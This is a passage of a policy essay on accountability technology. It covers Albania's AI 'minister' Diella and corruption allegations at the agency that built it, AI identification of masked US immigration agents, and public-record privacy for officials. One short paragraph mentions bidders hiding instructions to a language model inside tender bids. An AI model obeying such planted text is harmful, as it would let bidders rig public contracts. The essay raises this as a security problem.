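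This would protect honest officials but do little about corrupt ones whom leaders wanted to shield, because courts normally judge only the cases brought to them. To expose selective enforcement, the system would have to send every serious warning to the court and the party at the same time. An independent auditor could then compare the warnings that investigators pursued with those they dropped, and check a random sample of officials whom the system had never flagged. The public could see the totals by rank without learning the names of people who had done nothing wrong.

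Leaders could still use a warning without taking anyone to court, by blocking a promotion or quietly threatening an investigation, so officials would need a right to challenge these actions too. The monitoring would also have to cover the leaders' own contracts and assets, and someone other than the leaders would have to decide which records the system searches.

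## Albania: an AI minister for public tenders

China's tendering software warns investigators or advises a committee of experts. Albania's plan was more ambitious. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama put an AI system called Diella in his cabinet and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Three months later, prosecutors accused the heads of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders. The case concerns people at the agency, not the software, but the methods prosecutors describe are a good test of whether software could have prevented the alleged rigging.

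### A chatbot in the cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website, where it helped people obtain official documents. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. On 11 September, Rama presented it as a minister. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the new job as overseeing tenders and assessing each bid independently and objectively. When Rama took the idea to parliament, opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over him, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

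The title of minister did not change what the software could do. In *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, Shehu (2026) reported in February that Diella was still technically a chatbot. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions on its own. In November 2026, 14 months after the appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building the procurement system that Diella is supposed to supervise. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by next autumn, apparently meaning autumn 2027.

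Rama set out the plan in a speech published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that firms would no longer have to collect certificates from separate offices. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but the decisions would "remain human". Under this 2026 plan, Diella would help people choose the winners, rather than choose them itself as Rama seemed to promise in 2025.

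### Why replace an official with software?

An official who evaluates bids may want money, fear for their family or have a cousin who owns a construction company. A program has none of these motives or ties, so Rama said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). He had good reason to try something new, because Albania wants to join the European Union by 2030 and the European Commission has repeatedly named corrupt procurement as a major obstacle.

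Nobody can bribe a program, but a bidder may be able to fool one, for example by hiding instructions to a language model in the text of a bid. This is a security problem that engineers can work on.

Even if nobody can bribe the evaluator, people could still rig the tender, because the evaluator doesn't make all the choices that matter. Somebody still has to decide what the state will buy, which companies may bid, how many points each quality earns, which data the program uses and who may change it. Automating the evaluation moves discretion from human evaluators to the people who make these decisions.

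An invented example shows how much power they have. Company A offers to build a database for €1 million and scores 70 out of 100 for quality. Company B asks for €1.4 million and scores 95. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets proportionally fewer, so B gets 71.

| Weight given to price | Company A's score | Company B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88 | 81 | A |
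| 30% | 79 | 88 | B |

B wins if price counts for less than about 47% of the score. An official who knows that B's owner builds good but expensive databases can set the price weight at 30% before any bids arrive and defend it as a preference for quality, which it might well be. The software then adds up the points correctly, and B wins.

Automation can also make bribery more efficient. Bribing the person in charge of the software might give a bidder an advantage in every tender the software handles, rather than the one contract gained by bribing an evaluator.

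There is still a reasonable case for the technology. A program can apply the same criteria to every bidder and record each step, and companies that no longer have to visit government offices for certificates meet fewer officials who might ask for a bribe. Even if a human makes the final decision, a published recommendation would require that person to explain any departure from it. These benefits depend on who controls the program and who can read its records. According to Anliker, writing in a Swiss newspaper, AKSHI operates Diella and reports directly to Rama.

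### The accusations against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 a special court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest at the request of the Special Prosecution Against Corruption and Organised Crime (SPAK). Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the court imposed measures on eight people in all, including a senior Tirana police officer, whom it suspended. Prosecutors named two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, as the group's leaders, but both had evaded arrest.

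Prosecutors have investigated 19 tenders for which the state was prepared to pay up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). They allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated prices and sent millions of euros to companies connected with Agasi and Beqiraj.

The most detailed account of the alleged method is Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings, BIRN* (2025), which reprints an article by a network of investigative journalists who drew on the court's decision. According to this account, officials first set a price ceiling by averaging quotes from several companies, which then bid for the work. If a fair price is €1 million and the companies quote €1.8 million, €2 million and €2.2 million, the ceiling is €2 million, and a bid of €1.9 million looks like a saving.

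According to prosecutors, AKSHI also kept competitors out by demanding security certificates for work that involved no classified information. A company that prosecutors connect with Beqiraj won one such tender, for the Civil Aviation Authority. Prosecutors have not charged the company or its shareholder.

Gerond Meçe's company offered competitive prices but lacked certificates for its employees, and he kept appealing against AKSHI's criteria and decisions. Prosecutors allege that on 12 August 2025 men posing as investigators kidnapped him, drove him out of Tirana and threatened him until he agreed to withdraw his appeals.

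Beqiraj's company, Soft & Solution, made a profit of almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million in 2024. Agasi's company, EA Solution, reported that about 96% of its revenue was profit in its first three and a half months. Prosecutors suspect that EA Solution sold nothing real and existed to pass money from Soft & Solution to Agasi. High profits do not prove fraud, and prosecutors accept that a software business may need to buy few supplies.

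The public has heard little of the defence. Agasi has previously denied links to Rama, and Rama's office did not answer questions from Tirana Times before the newspaper reported the arrests. Rama has since said "we have to wait and see", according to Koha.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an investigation published in August 2026 by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), another network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. They alleged that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The development of Diella was not among the tenders under suspicion. A court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, though an appeals court later overturned part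 of what prosecutors had requested.

French police had arrested Beqiraj in July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Albanian police caught Agasi on 26 August. In October Karçanaj had to report to prosecutors twice a month while their investigation continued, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The allegations against her and the others remain unproven.

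### Would an incorruptible evaluator have stopped it?

If everything the prosecutors allege is true, a perfectly fair evaluation of the bids by software would have prevented only some of the abuse.

| Alleged method | Would honest software have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Setting the price ceiling from bidders' own quotes | Not unless it could compare them with other prices |
| Demanding unnecessary security certificates | No, it would have excluded companies without them |
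| Judging the favoured company leniently and disqualifying cheaper rivals | Probably |
| Arranging for other companies to submit sham bids | Only if it had data on links between bidders |
| Kidnapping a rival who kept appealing | No |

Rama's 2026 plan is better than his original promise in this respect, because it would extend the software's role to specifications and price ceilings. A program that compared each ceiling with what other countries pay could have helped identify AKSHI tenders that needed scrutiny. But AKSHI also ran the government's digital infrastructure, so if its leaders had wanted to protect a favoured company, they would have been well placed to influence the data and the program too.

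In the same speech, Rama defended Albania's record by saying that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. These figures are encouraging as a measure of openly uncompetitive contracts, but they don't measure sham competition, because a tender with one real bidder and two companies pretending to compete counts as having three bids.

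### Whom can a losing bidder question?

Akin reports that observers regard Diella's appointment as symbolic because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella, so members of parliament who want to know why a company won a tender should question him. They would learn little from the avatar, though it could produce something resembling an explanation. No penalty would matter to it, so questioning it would not be accountability in Bovens's sense.

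Human ministers can face penalties. In December 2025 prosecutors asked parliament to lift the immunity of Belinda Balluku, then the deputy prime minister. In November 2026, according to Kosova.Today's *SPAK dërgon në gjykatë dosjen ndaj ish-zv kryeministres Balluku* (2026), they sent a case against her and 27 other defendants to court, where they still have to prove it.

The only well-known lawsuit over Diella so far was brought by Anila Bisha, the actor whose face it uses. She agreed to let the government use her image and voice for the e-Albania assistant for one year, but says nobody told her that she would become the face of a minister. She is seeking €1 million from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. These are sensible defendants because they can pay, explain themselves or change the system. The government says her claim has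 no basis.

A company that lost a tender would have a harder time challenging the result, because it would need to find out which of several people caused it. To appeal properly, it would need the criteria and weights as they stood before the bids arrived, the software version and instructions, the register data the software used, its scores and reasons, and a log of anything a human changed afterwards. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August 2026 it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

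Officials could publish a cryptographic commitment to the criteria and the software before the bids arrived, so that nobody could replace either later without detection. An independent reviewer could then rerun the evaluation. The reviewer would also need to see rival bids, which contain business secrets, without revealing them to the company that appealed.

These records would show whether someone had changed a score, but not whether a criterion was dishonest. If Meçe had asked why an automated system excluded his company, the accurate answer would have been that its employees had no security certificates. He needed to question whoever had decided to require the certificates. For tenders that AKSHI classified as state secrets, a reviewer would also need the power to reject the classification, since prosecutors say officials used secrecy to limit competition.

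### How prosecutors uncovered the scheme

SPAK's prosecutors have families and bank accounts, so they lack the immunity that Rama claimed for Diella, but they could search for evidence outside the procurement files. In June 2025 they seized seven phones and a laptop from three apartments belonging to Agasi, and experts recovered thousands of messages, according to Alfapress. Investigators who visited EA Solution's office found another company's office there, with employees who said they worked for Soft & Solution. Investigators also traced a vehicle they believe the kidnappers used.

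Software could have helped with some of this. A new company with enormous profits and almost no purchases stands out in tax records, much as an unusually high score did in the Chinese lighting tender. But someone still had to visit the office and ask the employees who was paying them.

The prosecutors could also pursue people close to the government. In September 2026 a court put Vlora Hyseni, the head of the intelligence service, under house arrest on suspicion of disclosing secrets and helping Agasi while he was a fugitive. Hyseni acknowledged staying in contact with Agasi but told investigators he was working with her service, according to a broadcaster cited in *Albania’s Intelligence Chief Placed Under House Arrest as IT Contracts Probe Widens* (The Levant Files, 2026). *Albania’s Former Spy Chief Faces New Corruption and Money Laundering Investigation* (Tirana Times, 2026) reported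 that by November prosecutors were considering organised crime charges against her.

Prosecutors have to persuade judges, who can refuse them, as the appeals court partly did over the seized assets. Prosecutors are also slow. The alleged kidnapping happened two months after they took Agasi's phones, and many of the contracts were years old by the time of the arrests. Software that checked tenders before officials signed the contracts could save time and money, provided its warnings went directly to SPAK as well as to the government.

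## Masked immigration agents in the United States: citizens identifying officials

In Albania, the public relied on prosecutors to find out what officials had done. David Brin, an American science fiction writer, thinks citizens should be able to look for themselves. In 1998 he argued that cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, so the public should insist on using them to watch the powerful in return. This idea now faces a hard test in the United States, where masked federal immigration agents make arrests and activists use AI to identify them.

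### Brin's two cities

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society*, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, homes stay private, but anyone can watch through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer arresting a shoplifter in that city is careful about the shoplifter's rights because she knows that strangers may be watching.

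Brin thinks we have to choose between these cities because nobody can keep the cameras out. Cameras are getting smaller and cheaper, and powerful people will use them whether or not the law allows it. Brin (2015) adds that elites can evade privacy laws more easily than anyone else, so such laws mostly stop the public from watching. But a law that officials sometimes break can still limit what they do with the information, for example by keeping it out of court.

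Brin later gave Estonia as an example of the second city. By his account, the state tells Estonians which official has opened their records, and the official has to answer questions about why. This is closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a city full of public cameras, because a particular person has to explain their conduct.

A forum essay that borrows the book's title, *The Transparent Society*, goes further and proposes opening nearly everyone's life to everyone else, partly so that laboratory workers could notice a colleague making a dangerous virus. A reader replied that governments would carry out the plan "exactly halfway", exposing ordinary people while those at the top claimed national security exemptions. The essay's author answered that a halfway version should be undone, but the people with the power to undo it would be the ones benefiting from it. Another reader suggested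 watching the powerful first, since they already watch everyone else. *Is spying on our elites enough?*, a later forum post, suggests that exposure may not be enough, because only some leaks from powerful organisations have brought political change.

The best-known objection comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). He imagines a police officer demanding your identity card and you asking to see the officer's. The officer can search databases for your name, open a police record or put you on a watch list, while you can do very little with the officer's name. Schneier compares existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. In an invented example, a citizen has an exponent of 1 and an officer has an exponent of 2, and each goes from two units of information to four. The citizen's advantage grows from 2 to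 4 and the officer's from 4 to 16, so an equal exchange widens the gap.

Schneier still wants cameras pointed at the police. He describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on a music player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. Brin and Schneier both support exposing officials, but they disagree about whether doing so can make up for exposing everyone else.

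### Arrests in masks

John Sandweg, acting director of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) under President Obama, said he never saw agents wear masks when he ran the agency. He believes the practice began in March 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, said in July 2025 that he was not a "proponent" of masks but would let agents wear them. Reporters in Chicago also found federal agents' cars without proper licence plates.

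In a 1998 chapter, Brin wondered whether people would start wearing masks in public once anyone could search a crowd for a face. He seems to have been thinking of citizens who wanted privacy, but in this case government agents covered their faces while using force on the public.

ICE says the masks protect agents and their families from harassment. Masks also make it easier to impersonate an agent. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals posing as ICE agents had committed robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults in several states. The bureau urged real agents to identify themselves clearly and let people verify who they were.

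### Naming the wrong person

Dominick Skinner, an activist based in the Netherlands, runs a project that publishes the names of ICE staff. He estimates that he and his volunteers used AI to help identify at least 20 officials who had worn masks during arrests, Ng reports in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* The full list then had more than 100 names. Biometric Update's *US immigration crackdown spurs wave of digital resistance* puts it at over 200. The list includes office staff, whose names don't help identify who carried out a particular arrest.

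Skinner acknowledged that about 60% of the initial matches are wrong. Volunteers check the matches before publishing anything, so the 60% figure does not apply to the published list. Nobody outside the project seems to have measured the list's error rate, and ICE did not comment on its accuracy.

If 60 of 100 initial matches were wrong, volunteers who rejected 90% of the wrong names and kept all 40 correct ones would publish 46 names, six of which would belong to the wrong people. That is an error rate of 13%, or two or three people in a list of 20. To bring it below 1%, the volunteers would have to reject more than 99% of the wrong names. That might be difficult, because a stranger who looks enough like an agent to be matched by the software may also fool the volunteers.

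Someone the project wrongly names can't easily clear themselves, because the agency isn't saying who the masked agent was. An agent it names correctly faces a penalty without a hearing. Skinner said he believes in "public shaming and public accountability", but accountability also includes hearing the accused's explanation and weighing it, which shaming alone leaves out. A correct name can still help someone who wants to sue.

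Skinner says he publishes no addresses and discourages others from doing so, though he accepts that people can find an officer's address from a name. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called this use of AI "rather unreliable". He would prefer to let officers remove their personal details from the internet than to ban people from naming officers doing their jobs. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* is unsympathetic to masked agents but also treats the use of AI to identify them as unwelcome.

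American police departments have used a version of the same technique on civilians. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, supports the police using facial recognition but opposes the public using it on ICE agents. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who wants agents to identify themselves, worries about its reliability and its effect on privacy, whether the police or the public use it.

### How much danger are agents in?

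An ICE spokesperson said that Skinner's group and "others like them" were the reason agents wore masks. If Sandweg is right about when agents started wearing them, Skinner's project can't have been the original reason, because it started later, in mid-2025. But agents could still be in danger, and the government has published dramatic figures on the threat.

According to Colorado Public Radio's *Claims of huge rise in assaults against ICE drive responses* (2025), the official figure for the increase in assaults on ICE agents rose from 413% to 500% in a week, then to 700% by 8 July, 830% a week later and over 1,000% by early August. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, reported 275 assaults, compared with 19 in an earlier period. Athrappully (2026), in *DHS*, also reports a claimed 8,000% increase in death threats. That percentage is hard to interpret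 without the underlying counts, since a rise from one threat to 81 would produce it.

Court records show a much smaller increase. Sherry and Markus (2025), in *White House claims “more than 1,000%” rise in assaults on ICE agents*, found that charges for assaulting federal officers rose about 25% up to mid-September 2025, compared with the same period a year before. The Daily Beast reports that a newspaper analysis of five cities found 163 cases, up from 129, and that ICE agents were the alleged victims in about 60% of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Attacks on ICE up 1,000%?* reports that most of the alleged attacks caused no injury. In about 42% of the cases, people had shoved, spat on or flailed at officers, or thrown water bottles at them. The criminologist Charis Kubrin told the Los Angeles Times that the official percentage was misleading because it was calculated from a very small starting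 number.

Both sets of figures could be accurate. DHS counted incidents involving ICE alone, while the court records cover charges for attacks on all federal officers, and many incidents never lead to a charge. ICE also stepped up its operations in 2025, which created more chances for fights. A rate per arrest would be more informative than either figure. Some of the attacks were serious, and Sherry and Markus note that a few could have been deadly.

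None of these figures show whether masks protect agents. Someone who throws a bottle at an agent during an arrest doesn't need to know the agent's name. Masks are meant to prevent what might happen later, such as threats to the agent's family or an attack at home. A useful study would compare agents whose names became public with similar agents whose names did not.

### The courts block the states

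In September 2025 California passed the No Secret Police Act, which banned local and federal officers from wearing most masks, and the No Vigilantes Act, which required officers to display their agency and either a name or a badge number. The Justice Department sued, arguing that a state had no power to regulate federal officers and that the laws endangered them.

In February 2026 Judge Christina Snyder temporarily blocked the mask ban but left the identification law in place. She blocked the ban because it applied to federal officers but not to California's state officers, according to NC Criminal Law's *Federal Court Enjoins California’s Law* (2026). The US Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts federal law above state law, does not let states discriminate against the federal government. Snyder rejected the argument that agents needed masks to avoid exposure online and suggested that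 a redrafted law might survive, according to The Daily Signal's *Clinton-Appointed Judge Rules on Newsom-Backed Mask Ban for ICE*.

Ten days later, Judge Joseph Goodwin in West Virginia ruled on the arrest of Anderson Jesus Urquilla-Ramos, a 21-year-old from El Salvador with a valid work permit. Masked men in an unmarked car with no licence plate had seized him. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rebukes Masked ICE Arrests as ‘Secret-Policing’ Regime* (2026) quotes Goodwin's view that "an anonymous government is no government at all". He found that agents who routinely hide their identities during civil arrests violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. He allowed exceptions for undercover work and specific dangers, but the government had not identified any danger in this case. He ordered Urquilla-Ramos's release but did not require ICE to stop using masks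 in other arrests.

In October 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against California's identification law too. It held that a state can't directly regulate how federal officers do their jobs unless Congress allows it, so applying the same rule to state officers would not make such a law valid. On 17 November Snyder permanently barred California from enforcing either law against federal agents (Velie, 2026, *Judge bars California from unmasking ICE agents*).

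Other places have passed similar rules, and the Justice Department has challenged them. It sued Denver in October (Stoddard, 2026, *DOJ sues Denver over ordinance banning masks for federal law enforcement officers*). The other entries in the table come from the tracking project, except California's permanent injunction, which Velie reported.

| Place | Court action over its mask and identification rules |
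|---|---|
| California | Permanent injunction, November 2026 |
| Virginia | Preliminary injunction, June 2026 |
| Philadelphia | Preliminary injunction, July 2026 |
| New York | Preliminary injunction, August 2026 |
| Connecticut | Federal lawsuit, May 2026 |
| Maryland | Federal lawsuit, October 2026 |
| Denver | Federal lawsuit, October 2026 |

The Virginia judge accepted that enforcing the state's law would expose federal employees to a "real risk of physical harm", so judges disagree about the danger as well as the law. Illinois instead lets people sue over unconstitutional conduct during immigration enforcement, and a court deciding whether to award punitive damages must consider whether the agent wore a mask. The federal government is challenging that law too.

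In Congress, the VISIBLE Act, which Peters co-sponsored, would require immigration agents to identify themselves clearly. Blackburn's bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with the intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. In February 2026 Democrats held up DHS funding while demanding a ban on most masks, but a separate bill to ban them was unlikely to pass, according to NC Criminal Law.

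### The agents look back

In January 2026 Xenia Pantos, an occupational therapist in Portland, Maine, stopped for a few minutes to watch masked agents from a distance. Hours later a man who said he was from DHS phoned Pantos's wife, Carly Williams, whose car Pantos had been driving. According to Williams, the caller said people who watched agents were going onto a domestic terrorist watch list (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE denies having a protester database*). When the couple crossed the Canadian border in Pantos's own car two months later, an officer asked about Williams's car. DHS declined to comment on their story. Pantos has since been too frightened to observe agents.

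DHS denies having a database of domestic terrorists, and Lyons told members of Congress in April that ICE has no database of protesters. But he wrote in his letter that the agency collects biographic and biometric information about people it suspects of breaking the law or endangering officers. If it doesn't arrest them, it keeps the information as an official record. The number of observers this covers depends on what ICE considers suspicious, and DHS officials have described filming agents and posting the videos as a threat to the agents' safety.

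EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which the privacy organisation and three women filed in July, alleges that DHS secretly adopted a policy of recording people who watch its agents. It quotes a memo that told agents to "capture all images, license plates, identifications" and other information about protesters. The women say agents photographed or filmed them while they observed peacefully, and that DHS later cancelled their trusted traveller status, which speeds up airport and border checks. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free speech rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

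If they are, they support Schneier's objection, because both sides had cameras but only the government could act on what it saw without persuading anyone else. After months of work, volunteers using AI could offer a list of names, some possibly wrong. An agent could use a photo of an observer's licence plate to find out where the observer lived, and the agent's department could make it harder for the observer to travel.

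### A number that only a court can trace

Agents could instead wear a large number that anyone can film but only a court or complaints body can match to a name. California's identification law came close to this by accepting a badge number in place of a name. The appeals court objected to a state imposing the rule, so Congress or ICE itself could still adopt it.

Suppose an agent breaks a bystander's arm. The bystander sends a video showing the agent's number to the complaints body, which looks up the number and checks whether duty records place that agent at the scene. After hearing the agent's account, the body can refer the case to a prosecutor or give the agent's name to the bystander's lawyer. People who see the video online learn only the number, so they can't use it to find the agent's family.

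Randomly assigned identification numbers would also prevent most misidentification if they were long enough. If 10,000 agents have five-digit numbers, a random misreading has a one in ten chance of matching another agent's number. With eight digits, the chance is one in 10,000. The duty records would catch most of the remaining errors.

Activists could still use AI to identify an agent who wears a number but no mask, so agents facing a specific threat might need to wear both. An impostor could print a fake number, so the public would also need a phone line that confirms whether a number is genuine without revealing the agent's name.

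Deciding how long an agent should keep the same number is harder. A permanent number lets journalists notice that the same agent appears in six violent videos, but if the agent's name ever leaks, the number links that person to every recorded arrest. Changing the number each month limits that damage but also hides the pattern from the public, so the complaints body would have to look for repeat offenders and publish what it found.

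The scheme depends on who holds the key. If DHS held it, an injured bystander would need help from the department they were accusing. An inspector general would be more independent, but would be far easier for a president to dismiss than a federal judge. But a judge would need investigators to examine complaints. The key could also be split between a court and a complaints body, so that neither could look up a name alone and the key would be harder to steal or misuse.

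Whoever holds the key needs accurate records of which agent wore which number. DHS could publish a cryptographic commitment to each day's list so that nobody could rewrite it after a complaint, but someone could still enter false information at the start. Agents must also face a penalty for not wearing a number, because one who plans to break the law would take it off. Congress could make the agency pay damages whenever it can't identify who was present. The complaints body would need to answer before the deadline to sue and, where possible, keep complainants' names from the agency, since people like Pantos may otherwise be too afraid to come forward.

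Estonia's rule could protect both agents and the people who observe them. An agent would learn when someone had traced their number, with a delay if an investigation required it. Observers would learn when an agent had looked up their licence plate, and Williams could have asked a named official why someone had phoned her.

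## Public records and personal safety: addresses, ownership registers and a leaked ruling

A number on a masked agent's uniform could let a court trace the agent without revealing the agent's name to strangers. Legislators and judges can't work under a number, because the public has to know who makes and interprets the law. But public records often also show where they live and what they own, and occasionally a leak shows how they are about to vote. Outsiders can use all of this to catch corruption, but it can also help someone who wants to frighten or kill a decision-maker.

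### The Minnesota shootings

Early on 14 June 2025 Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, went to the homes of four Minnesota legislators. He shot and critically wounded John Hoffman, a state senator, and his wife Yvette. He later killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House of Representatives, and her husband Mark. Boelter pleaded guilty to federal charges and in July 2026 received two life terms plus 40 years (Schmidt and Lauer, 2026, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*). He still faced state murder charges. The Hoffmans have fitted steel doors and no longer receive mail at home.

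Boelter admitted spending months identifying and stalking his targets. Police found notebooks in his car that named more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's address next to her name, according to an FBI affidavit described in The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025). They also found a list of data brokers, which collect personal information and sell it to almost anyone. Brokers combine many sources, so the list doesn't show where any particular address first became public.

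Amy Klobuchar, a US senator for Minnesota whose name was in the notebooks, said that Boelter had some names without addresses and did not go to those people's homes. If she is right, missing addresses may have saved lives. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute was less convinced that hiding addresses would help, according to Roll Call's *Worried about political violence, some want to scrub home addresses*. He said that politicians are easy to find, and that the gunmen who shot Representatives Gabby Giffords and Steve Scalise did not attack them at home. But officials' families are usually at home too, and few legislators have guards there at night.

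### What the threat figures count

Killings like these are rare, but threats are common. The main figures come from the U.S. Capitol Police's *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2025* (2026), the U.S. Marshals Service's *Protective Investigations* (2026) and a Brennan Center survey of state legislators. Each measures something different. The Marshals' fiscal year ends in September.

| Source | What it counts | Figures |
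|---|---|---|
| Capitol Police | Concerning statements, behaviour and messages aimed at members of Congress, their families, their staff or the Capitol complex | 14,938 cases in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024 |
| Marshals Service | Threats to federal judges, counting a judge again for each new investigation | 564 threats to 396 judges in fiscal 2025, and 347 threats to 266 judges in fiscal 2026 up to 15 June |
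| Brennan Center | State legislators who reported a threat or attack in the previous three years | More than 40% in 2023 |

The Capitol Police figure rose by 58% in a year, but the description of what it covers also changed. The 2024 count covered "concerning statements and direct threats" against members, families and staff (U.S. Capitol Police, *USCP Threat Assessment Cases for 2024*, 2025), and its description did not mention behaviour or the Capitol complex. The police also say their outreach has led to more reporting. Some of the increase may therefore come from a broader definition and more reporting, and many of the cases may not involve a threat of violence.

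The Marshals' investigations in the first eight and a half months of fiscal 2026 involved about a tenth of the roughly 2,600 active federal judges. If threats continued at the same pace, the full year would bring about 490, fewer than in 2025 and well below the 630 in 2023. But ABC News' *US judges reveal panic buttons, private security in chilling new reports* (2026) reports that, according to the courts' administrative agency, "security incidents of significant concern" rose by 57% in fiscal 2025, while the Marshals' count of threats rose by only 11%. Both figures could be accurate if a larger share of the incidents had become serious.

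The survey of state legislators is the weakest of the three. Only 354 legislators replied, fewer than 5% of those asked, and the Brennan Center accepts that those who had experienced hostility may have been more likely to respond. If insults and harassment count as well, the share of respondents affected rises to 89%.

A threat can influence a judge even if no attack follows. One of the 34 judges interviewed for Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) considered a different ruling to protect the judge's family, and agonised for nearly an hour before following the law. Almost every sitting judge in a separate study, summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, said that threats had not affected their rulings, though judges would have good reason to say so even if it were untrue. One judge in that study received more than 700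 threatening calls after someone posted the floor plan of the judge's home. Strangers have also sent pizzas to judges' homes, which shows the judges that somebody has their address. The pizzas were sent in the name of Daniel Anderl, who was killed in 2020 by someone who had come to attack his mother, Judge Esther Salas.

This is the main reason to think that disclosure can weaken accountability as well as strengthen it. An appeals court that overturns a ruling has to consider the judge's reasons and explain its own, but someone who changes a ruling by threatening the judge's children doesn't have to do either. Threats can also affect who takes the job. Future Caucus' *A state lawmaker was assassinated last year. Who is keeping others safe?* reports, based on interviews and surveys with 89 young state lawmakers, that threats discourage people from running for office or staying in it.

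### What Minnesota now hides

In May 2026 Minnesota made the street addresses on campaign finance and lobbying reports private, including those of donors. The bill passed the House 118 to 15 and the Senate 46 to 21, according to The Center Square's *Walz signs bipartisan bill shielding election-related addresses in Minnesota*. Legislators had been less protected than judges. EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Public Officials* lists 12 states with laws shielding officials' personal information. Minnesota's law covered judges and court staff, and only Hawaii's explicitly covered legislators.

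Voters could previously use a candidate's street address to check that the candidate lived in the district. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 101--H.F.No. 4239*, candidates for most offices must show an election official a driving licence or other proof of address. They can then ask to keep the address private without giving a reason, whereas before they had to cite something like a police report or a reasonable fear for their safety. If they make this request and the office requires residence by the filing deadline, the official has one business day to check that the address is in the right district. If it isn't, the candidate comes off the ballot, though a court can review the decision. The official checks a public address this way only if a voter asks, so private addresses get closer scrutiny in this respect.

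Leaders of the main parties in the legislature can also obtain the addresses of candidates for their own chamber. They may use the addresses only for official business, may not pass them on, and must delete them within 30 days.

The change temporarily made other information harder to find. The Minnesota Campaign Finance and Public Disclosure Board's *Review of changes to campaign finance and public disclosure laws* (2026) explains that the board had to take all its reports offline by 25 May, remove the addresses and repost everything filed since 2022 by 16 November, almost two weeks after the election. The board had to start with candidates' recent reports, but some voters may still have gone without older records during the campaign.

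The law also can't remove copies that brokers already hold. Minnesotans can ask companies to delete their personal data, but IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the state's privacy law exempts information lawfully available from government records. People-search companies have long claimed that most of what they publish falls under exemptions like this. Removing addresses from political filings closes one source, but it might have made no difference to Boelter.

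### Who really owns a company

Suppose a minister awards a contract to a company that the minister secretly owns through two other companies. The public needs to know the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that a 2015 directive required EU countries to create registers of these owners. Members of the public could search them only if they showed a "legitimate interest", such as investigating money laundering. A 2018 directive let anyone search them.

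Two owners in Luxembourg asked the national ownership register to hide their details from the public, but it refused. One said publicity would put him at risk of kidnapping and violence because he often travelled to unstable countries. In November 2022, the EU's highest court ruled on their cases and struck down the EU rule that opened these registers to everyone (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20*, 2022).

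The judges accepted that fighting money laundering was a good reason to collect the information, but they objected to letting a potentially unlimited number of people see it. A list of someone's companies gives a picture of their wealth, and once strangers have copied it, the owner can do little to prevent abuse. Tax Journal's *CJEU casts doubt on beneficial ownership registers* quotes the court's finding of a "serious interference" with the rights to privacy and data protection. The court held that the rule went further than was strictly necessary. EU institutions had argued that "legitimate interest" was too hard to define, but the court replied that this didn't justify giving everyone access.

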